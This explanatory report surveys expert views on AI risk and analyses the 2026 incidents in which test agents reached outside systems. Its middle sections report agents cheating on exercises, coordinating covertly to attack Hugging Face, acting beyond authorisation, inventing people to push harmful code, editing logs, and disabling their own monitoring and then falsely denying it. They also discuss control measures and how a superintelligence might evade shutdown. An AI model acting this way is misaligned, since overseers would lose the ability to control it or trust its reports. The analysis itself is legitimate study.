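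This researcher belongs to UCL's 87% and to the 10.6% who worry most about malicious use. In the AI Impacts survey, she belongs to the "over half" and to the 72%. Her answers are consistent because the UCL team asked her to pick one worry from many, while AI Impacts asked her how likely one particular risk was. In principle, all of the 96.6% who didn't name existential risk to the UCL team could have put its probability at 10%.

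A researcher could really believe in a 10% chance of human extinction and still worry more about hackers. Criminals already hack hospitals, whereas the extinction question she answered had no deadline, so she may have been thinking of the next century. She may also believe that she can do something about hospital security but nothing about superintelligence.

Still, the reply has some merit. A respondent who had never considered the question before the survey might answer 10% to mean "unlikely, but who knows". In that case, her greatest worry is a better guide to her beliefs than her estimate. The UCL result is a reason to suspect that many of the AI Impacts estimates are held with little confidence.

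### Why experts disagree

Mixed opinions like hers are common. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a 2025 paper and grouped them by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and 28.8% had ambiguous views. These scientists were rating AI's effects on society, so a person in the largest group may have been thinking only of misinformation or unemployment.

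Field (2025) asked directly about catastrophe in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, but had only 111 respondents, 87 of whom reached the final third of the survey. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster.) Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They may think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the risk deserves research but gets too much media attention.

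Field also asked how well the experts knew some AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew such ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

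Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it shows that differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

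Field's own experiment also counts somewhat against the explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, three of which warned about dangerous technology, and no text clearly changed opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect the warnings to have had some effect. LeCun doesn't fit the explanation either, since he has publicly debated instrumental convergence with Russell and Bengio.

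### Who asked, and who answered?

| Survey | Respondents | What the team asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | The one thing about AI that worries you most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | The probability of extinction or a similar disaster | 38% to 51% gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | The probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Over half gave at least 10% |
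| Bao and colleagues, published 2025 | 2,352 | Ratings of AI's risks and benefits to society | 40.9% rated both as high |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agreed |

Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when it would be possible to automate every human occupation fully, and the 50% date was 2116. The forecasts are 69 years apart, even though the two events sound almost identical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists this sensitivity to framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

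Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey in 2023. He declined because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings of the extinction question drew similar answers. That is good evidence that no single slanted phrase produced the result, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because every version asked people to estimate the probability of a terrible outcome. The UCL question has the opposite fault, because people could name only one worry, so a remote danger had to compete with problems already in the news.

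Dietterich's refusal also illustrates self-selection. Only about one in seven of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. If worried researchers, meaning those who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, were twice as likely to respond as the others and made up half of the respondents, they would be only a third of everyone invited. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. The UCL survey, which had a lower response rate, may have attracted people especially interested in AI's social effects.

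Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers.

Each team also had its own outlook. AI Impacts studies existential risk, and its blog publishes essays arguing that AI is dangerous. The UCL team works at a centre for responsible innovation. In its paper, it criticises the AI Impacts survey and urges policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Field ran the survey during a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, and warns that scepticism about AI safety "could be catastrophic". There is no sign that any of them misreported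 an answer, but each team's outlook shows in the question it chose, so it helps to read each question's wording before the headline result.

### What has changed since 2024?

The UCL and AI Impacts surveys are about two years old. Tech Brew pointed out that the UCL data predate models that reason at length before they answer. Both surveys also predate this year's break-ins by AI agents.

Experts' expectations have already proved too cautious in at least one case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 14 years before that deadline. This favours the higher estimate, though a single success can't prove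 the lower one wrong.

Newer evidence suggests more concern, though none of it repeats the earlier questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 international experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A wave of fraud could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so LeCun could accept many of these estimates without worrying about extinction. Assuming practical safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment as well as weapons.

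Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories.

In the UCL survey, by contrast, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Hype was the top worry for 7% of them, compared with 4% of other researchers. Both findings can be right, because most companies that employ AI researchers aren't trying to build superintelligence.

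*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition by AI company employees, warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Its 1,171 signers also wrote that AI could help create a dramatically better future, so they share the mixture of hope and fear that Grace found. The petition records only who signed, so it doesn't show what share of their colleagues refused.

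The most direct recent evidence on whether researchers think development should continue is a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which weakens any claim that most researchers want to go faster. But the figure combines people who agree with Amodei and people who agree with Yudkowsky.

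### How large is the group that agrees with LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor?

None of these teams asked the same people both whether AI development should continue and whether catastrophe should be a main concern. Any estimate of how many researchers want development to continue and reject the warnings must therefore rely on answers to other questions, and it depends on how firmly someone must reject the warnings to be counted.

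By a loose standard, most AI researchers hold this view. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, and at most 12% named a greatest worry related to existential risk, alignment or advanced AI. Even if all of that 12% were among the 87%, about three quarters of the researchers would think AI at least as beneficial as it is risky and worry most about something else. This standard is too loose because it includes the X-ray researcher, who sees a 10% chance of disaster and wants more safety research.

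A better standard is to count researchers who expect AI to do more good than harm and consider an extreme disaster very unlikely. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers were optimists, and 52% of those optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, so roughly 35% of all respondents met both conditions. Bao's positive group is smaller, at 20.6%, and the group of Field's respondents who called catastrophic risks overstated is a little larger, at 43%. These results are consistent with a share of between a fifth and two fifths. The true figure may now be near the bottom of that range if concern has grown since the surveys, as newer evidence suggests.

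LeCun's view, that there is nothing to worry about, must be rarer. Of Field's respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at most 23% could share his view, and some of those were neutral.

His doubts about today's methods had much wider support. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce it. Both surveys came before this year's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

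## Do the AI agent incidents of 2026 count against these researchers?

Most of those surveys came before 2026, when AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor had all said that people could keep AI under control, so the incidents test their views.

### What happened

The best-known incident took place in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security exercises tried to cheat. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated without taking payment from OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of its investigators, found that 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had discovered a way to communicate, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She had expected to learn that a few agents had got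 out. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) quotes her account. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Anthropic found four cases in its own tests in which Claude gained access to outside systems, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

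The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident in its testing of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude took actions that affected real people or organisations without the testers' authorisation, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to try to get harmful code approved for a public software project. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

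Some incidents involved no hacking. In July a small Anthropic model, practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

### LeCun blames the tests

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". A sandbox is a sealed-off environment where software can run without affecting anything outside. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

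Much of the evidence supports him. Founding Fuel's *How rogue AI agents could blindside India* points out that OpenAI had effectively left the boundary of its agents' environment open, so the agents did not break out of a well-sealed one. One partner company had built all the tests in Anthropic's four cases. Anyone watching OpenAI's agents closely should have noticed 70,000 messages.

The British case fits less well. AISI had deliberately given Claude internet access, as it usually did in its tests, so the sandbox didn't leak. LeCun could still call that bad design, and AISI has since ended the practice. But Claude overstepped in only 9 of the 43 runs, so the test's design can't be the whole explanation. How Claude pursued its task must also have mattered.

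LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were asked is also less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI asked them to solve exercises, and they attacked another company while cheating. Much like Russell's coffee robot, they pursued their stated goal by means their makers would have forbidden. LeCun can reply that the coffee robot had no guardrails and that he has always said language models lack them too. If so, he and the safety researchers agree about the fault in today's agents but disagree about how much it matters.

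The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the OpenAI case a "normal accident" in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The sociologist Charles Perrow used that term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another. On this view, engineers can usually see afterwards how they could have prevented a particular accident, but they can't prevent every accident.

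Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human and obscures other issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the word but still sees risks. Gebru and Bender warned in 2023 that such language lets a system's makers avoid responsibility. They are right about responsibility, but people also need to know how dangerous a system is, whoever is to blame for what it does.

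### Safety researchers see a failure of alignment

Many safety researchers think the incidents show that developers can't reliably make agents do what people intend. They expect the problem to grow as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. In an interview quoted in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Agent Swarms* (Cuofano, 2026), Cotra called the Hugging Face attack potentially "the clearest warning shot we ever get for loss of control". She was less worried about any wish to escape than about the agents coordinating on a large scale and knowingly going beyond what they were authorised to do.

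Anthropic's explanation combines this view with LeCun's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor security and two alignment problems: a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning". In its September assessment, it found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An office worker does something similar if she is told that a fire alarm is a drill, smells smoke and keeps typing because her report is due. The false instructions partly excuse the models, as they would partly excuse her.

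It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned"* (2026). In AISI's test, which covered just 43 runs of one model, the rate was more than one in five. Anthropic searched runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whereas AISI's agents all had it, so the lower rate may be due more to barriers to access than to better behaviour.

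The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control, recorded more than 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June (The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026)). This is some evidence that the problem is growing, but if people also gave agents twice as much work in July, the rate of failure didn't rise. To show that more capable models behave worse, researchers would need to give older and newer models the same test.

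### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle ground

Six days after Coxon's resignation, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offered a "middle ground" between safety researchers and cybersecurity specialists. They agree with the specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and say known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents, so they are less confident than LeCun that companies already know how to prevent such incidents.

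Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to put more effort into AI control, which means limiting and monitoring what a system can do, whatever its goals are. A bank does something like alignment when it tries to hire honest cashiers, and something like control when it counts the tills every night and requires two people to open the safe. They think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment, partly because companies have neglected existing control techniques.

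These researchers are probably right about the next few improvements, since OpenAI could have used ordinary precautions to prevent much of what happened. But control requires someone who can recognise a harmful action. The bank's nightly count works because the manager can add up. If an agent does work that nobody at the company understands, its overseers may have to rely on its honesty after all.

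Kapoor and Narayanan also object to treating every agent that escapes control as a potential catastrophe. They would rather identify specific dangers and build defences against each one. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, and also want defences against biological weapons and military AI. They think better agents could plausibly give attackers the advantage over defenders, whereas LeCun expects defenders to benefit more in the long run.

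A list of specific dangers covers only those somebody has thought of. Cotra, who evaluates AI for a living, was surprised that hundreds of agents had organised themselves into teams. This is a reason to keep some general protection, such as limits on what any agent can reach, alongside defences against particular threats.

### What they got wrong and what held up

Kapoor and Narayanan say they made three mistakes. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, before most people use it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking, because they gave too little weight to "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be far better at some tasks than at others that look no harder.

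Their neglect of development and testing matters most for their 2025 argument that slow diffusion would give society time to react. These agents affected outsiders without any hospital or law firm having to adopt them first. The evidence that most businesses use AI sparingly is still good evidence about the economy, but it provides little reassurance about a laboratory that tests hacking agents on a computer connected to the internet.

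These researchers' misplaced trust in companies weakens the claim that an AI system must prove itself in small jobs before anyone gives it large ones. The claim assumes that employers check the system's work. OpenAI and Anthropic employ leading experts on AI safety, yet both missed basic faults in their tests. A smaller company with no safety team may well do worse.

AI's abilities are uneven, which is a problem for anyone who judges its danger by its average ability. An agent that produces a poor spreadsheet may be excellent at finding weaknesses in software. LeCun's argument from clumsy robots has the same problem.

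Kapoor and Narayanan think many of their distinctive claims have survived, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, AI develops without sudden leaps, so dangerous behaviour should appear in a weak form before it can do serious damage. They point out that when the public learned about this year's agents, the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. People also reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, and Kapoor and Narayanan give the safety community some credit for that reaction.

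The July attack fits this well, because the agents made little effort to hide from human investigators. The British incident fits less well, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity after somebody publicly questioned its code. In October, after the essay appeared, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of the agents had falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation, though it said the cause could be benign over-persistence. These attempts at concealment were clumsy, but people would not know about any that succeeded.

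### Will there be time to correct a dangerous system?

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Cotra that the Hugging Face attack was a warning. They expect more warnings before anything terrible happens, while she thinks there may never be a clearer one. Their underlying disagreement is about whether people will have time to notice and correct a dangerous system.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar diagnosis from a much larger set of arguments. They studied what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to sort the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements.

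For existential risk, the models compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises that caused each disagreement. The table compares the results with those expected if every type of premise were equally likely to cause a disagreement. It leaves out definitions, which contributed little.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
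| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

One of the pairs was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They both consider human extinction unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about whether its abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects many well-behaved AI systems to help contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks people can try again after a cybersecurity failure but not after an existential disaster.

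The study is limited because one podcast host chose all the guests and the interviews ended before the July attack. Two people checked a sample of 200 arguments and had no reservations about how the models extracted 196 of them, but that doesn't validate the later comparisons between speakers. Still, the result matches the dispute over the incidents, in which LeCun and Cotra agree about most of the facts but draw opposite conclusions.

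This year's incidents were recoverable by Yampolskiy's standard. Anthropic could notify the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and AISI could turn off internet access for later tests. The incidents therefore show how well companies prevent and repair small failures, but they are weak evidence about a system that could resist repair.

### The checkpoints argument

People who expect to have time often assume that humanity would have to make several bad decisions before AI could destroy it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument, and list five points at which people could intervene:

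1. Developers can decide not to build a superintelligence.
2. People can keep control of the electricity, chips and other resources it needs.
3. Societies can stop short of automating the whole economy.
4. Governments can keep AI away from weapons of mass destruction.
5. Operators can shut down a system that becomes threatening.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that anyone who fears a doomsday computer should not build one. Blake Richards and three colleagues argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people to maintain its hardware, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

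Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in any checkpoint after the first, because by then the superintelligence would already exist. It might earn money by trading, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. This reply is convincing if a superintelligence would be better than people at nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't accept that, since they think people using AI can keep up with AI in most fields.

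The first checkpoint is more promising, but it works only if developers can recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and all of them agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and companies that compete for profit have a reason to play down the danger. There are some signs of restraint, such as OpenAI's delay in releasing a new model in late September (listed in Ortutay's timeline), but one company's delay doesn't stop its competitors.

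Another difficulty, which the incidents illustrate, is that people may pass a checkpoint without knowing it. Claude got into the four outside systems because someone configured a test badly, not because anyone at Anthropic decided to let it in. In at least one case, the company took months to find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system | January | Anthropic found it in August |
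| OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki to communicate | By late May | Early September |
| AI agents tried to enter a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | A research laboratory reported it on 28 September |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July | OpenAI announced its role in late July |
| A Claude model sent a false tip to a police website | 18 July | Anthropic disclosed it in October |

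Some of these delays were due to secrecy rather than ignorance. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months. But the research laboratory Transluce did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled its agents' other activity. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and reported it to the FBI, but didn't know who or what was responsible.

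These delays don't refute the continuity hypothesis, because the warnings still came before serious harm. But a warning helps only if somebody notices it in time. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case, nearly as long as the leading models took to make their leap on ARC-AGI-3. If AI keeps improving at that rate, a company could still be investigating a weak model's misbehaviour when a much stronger one is already running.

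### What each explanation predicts

An incident happens only when an agent attempts something out of bounds and a barrier fails to stop it. Suppose agents make such an attempt in one run in 100, and barriers let through one attempt in 100. There will be about one incident in every 10,000 runs. If the next model makes five times as many attempts, but better barriers let through only one in 500, the rate of incidents will stay the same.

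LeCun's explanation is mostly about barriers, while safety researchers worry more about the attempts, so both could be partly right. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that barriers can keep up if companies invest in them. The predictions below follow from the three explanations, though supporters of those explanations may not have stated the predictions in this form.

| Explanation | What should happen next | What would count against it |
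|---|---|---|
| The tests were badly built | Incidents become rare once companies fix their sandboxes, even with stronger models | Agents keep getting out of sandboxes that independent security experts have approved |
| Alignment is failing | In identical tests, stronger models make more attempts, or more harmful ones, and hide them better | Stronger models make fewer attempts, and not merely because they recognise the test |
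| Companies neglect control | Companies that invest in control have fewer incidents, and failures elsewhere come to light while they are still small | Careful companies do no better than careless ones, or a disaster happens without smaller warnings |

A useful experiment would be to run several generations of models through the same exercises, in a sandbox that outside experts had tried to break, and count every escape attempt, including the failures. If attempts rose with each generation but none succeeded, the result would support both LeCun's view that good engineering can contain today's agents and safety researchers' view that newer agents need more containment.

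A fall in the number of reported incidents would be harder to interpret. LeCun could credit better sandboxes, while a pessimist could suspect that agents had learned to avoid detection. An auditor could check by planting 100 known violations in a company's records. If the company's monitors caught 60 of them and had also found 12 real violations, there were probably about 20 real violations in total. This assumes that real violations are as easy to spot as planted ones, so the estimate would be too low if agents had become good at hiding theirs.

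## Why do they oppose slowing or pausing AI development?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on advanced AI without waiting for audits of that kind. Amodei had published his own plan, and the director of the Center for AI Safety was calling for an indefinite pause. LeCun rejects a slowdown outright. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to restrictions on who may build powerful AI, and they support some rules that would probably slow companies down.

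### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new leading model or using one internally. Government agencies, or firms they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Lifland quotes two stronger proposals from the plan: the government could block a model's release or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

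Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. In their model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's plan is a mild slowdown.

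According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bills would each create a regulator in the US Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They would also let states pass stronger laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and have since released a discussion draft.

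| Proposal | Main backers | What would happen to a new leading model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations would evaluate it, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | The developer would need approval before releasing it |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company would test it, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
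| Amodei's plan | Dario Amodei | Outsiders would test it, and it could not help build a stronger model for 60 to 90 days |
| Indefinite pause | Dan Hendrycks | If it needed one of the biggest training runs, nobody would train it |

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a pause on frontier AI at a *New York Times* conference in November. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reported that he would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks said that he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years.

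### What would a delay cost?

Anyone who thinks AI will do a great deal of good has a reason to want it soon. Amodei feels this strongly. In his September essay, he wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up.

Countries that are behind may see a greater risk in slowing down. In September, Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae* reported that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said his country did not have the luxury of slowing down. Bae argued that a front-runner adjusting its speed is in a completely different position from a country still catching up, which could lose ground in industry and national security. He isn't one of the sceptics, and he also urged caution about unlimited acceleration.

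Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about rules that stop people from using AI well. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a law that labels all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk". An insurer might use one program to decide claims and another to read scanned forms, and the law would burden both. But they don't think regulation always slows adoption. An American law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online business.

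The argument from lost benefits is much stronger against an indefinite pause than against Amodei's waiting period. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, laboratory research is a small part of the time medical AI takes to reach patients. A 90-day wait in the laboratory would therefore delay a treatment by about 90 days at most, and perhaps not at all if hospitals were still learning to use the previous model. Hendrycks adds that the leading laboratories, apart from Google, have few people working on healthcare, and some have one or none. That weakens the companies' claim that they are hurrying to help patients, although outside scientists can also use general-purpose models for medical research.

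### Why phishing is a job for mail filters

Governments can try to limit who has a dangerous technology, or they can prepare for many people having it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the first policy nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons policy. Their examples include licences to build AI, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. They prefer the second policy, which they call resilience, and illustrate the choice with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password.

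Suppose a criminal wants to get into a large company's network. He might use AI at each of four steps:

1. Collect what the company's employees have posted about themselves on social media.
2. Pick out the people who have revealed the most.
3. Write each of them a personal, persuasive email.
4. Use the passwords they give away to enter their accounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that none of the tasks in a phishing scam is malicious in itself. Recruiters also study people's profiles, and marketing departments also want persuasive emails. An email asking a customer to click a link and rearrange a delivery could have the same wording whether a courier or a fraudster sent it. The harm comes from how the criminal combines the tasks. A model given only a request for an email can't determine how the email will be used, so training it to refuse fraud either fails or blocks honest users.

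A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, to help it judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make people less safe, because it breaks the security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs. Anyone who broke into the model could then steal the search history.

They would rather put defences where attacks arrive. Against phishing, a mail filter can look for suspicious patterns across many messages, a browser can warn about a fake website, an operating system can block unauthorised access, and employers can train their staff. None of this requires knowing which model wrote the emails. As a made-up example, suppose a fraudster sends a million emails and filters stop 99% of them, so 10,000 people each get one. If 2% of them click the link and browsers block 90% of those visits, there are 20 victims. If AI makes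 the emails so persuasive that 10% click, there are 100 victims, and the filters have to stop 99.8% of the emails to bring the number back to 20.

Narayanan and Kapoor see value in alignment, which they say reduces biased and harmful answers and deters casual criminals. Their argument is convincing for a chatbot that writes one email at a time, but weaker for an agent that carries out the whole attack, because the agent sees all four steps. A criminal could still divide the work among several agents. If he used a closed model, its developer might notice one customer requesting thousands of similar emails to strangers, but no developer can monitor a model the criminal runs on his own computer.

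Phishing is also a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor because the attacks are common and mostly small, so security teams can study millions of failed attempts and improve their filters. For biological weapons, they would similarly put the defences where an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment. That is sensible, but a defence against an engineered virus may have to work the first time.

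### Defenders need capable AI too

A slowdown might also take tools away from the people who protect computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to find what makes it fail. Google added language models to its fuzzing tools and found flaws in open-source software more effectively. If developers trained every model to refuse such work, defenders would lose the tool, while determined attackers could train their own models.

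Targets of AI attacks have already used AI to defend themselves. At the conference where Hendrycks called for a pause, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face explained how the company had fought back with AI. Amodei agrees with this part of the sceptics' case, and expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

But it doesn't follow that everyone should have each new model as soon as possible. If a model is good at hacking, its developer could give it to hospitals and software companies three months before releasing it to the public. Defenders need a head start because they have to repair the flaws they find. A hospital may take weeks to install a repair on equipment it can't switch off, while criminals can use a flaw the day they find it. Under Hendrycks's pause, defenders would keep today's models, and AI companies could use the time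 to help repair critical infrastructure.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restricting AI's hacking abilities would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. In September 2026, they wrote that better agents could plausibly change that balance, and that the evidence already justified urgent action. They still prefer to help defenders, but their original reason for rejecting restrictions is now weaker.

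### Licences, open-weight models and surveillance

If a government allowed only five companies to train the most powerful models, it could inspect them more easily than five hundred, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this would create new dangers. Thousands of businesses would depend on the same few models, so an attacker who found a flaw in one could use it against every business that used it. In the 2000s, malicious programs called worms spread in a similar way because nearly all computers ran Microsoft Windows. And if someone stole one company's model, a government that had relied on keeping it secret might have few other defences ready.

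Open-weight models give more people both the power of AI and the chance to study it. Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model in ways that a company selling access rarely permits. Under a strict licensing system, only employees of a few companies could do much of the research needed to make leading models safe. LeCun argues more broadly that open models let people build assistants for many languages, values and interests, and he credits Meta's release of Llama 2 with jump-starting the modern AI industry.

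Open-weight models can help criminals too, so Narayanan and Kapoor favour judging them by marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what already exists. If a fraudster can get equally good scam emails from a closed chatbot, an open model that writes them adds little risk. The first open model able to break into a hospital's computers without help could add much more.

A ban would also need enforcement. At the November conference, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments would have to watch more and more people, because the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about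 $1 million in ten years.

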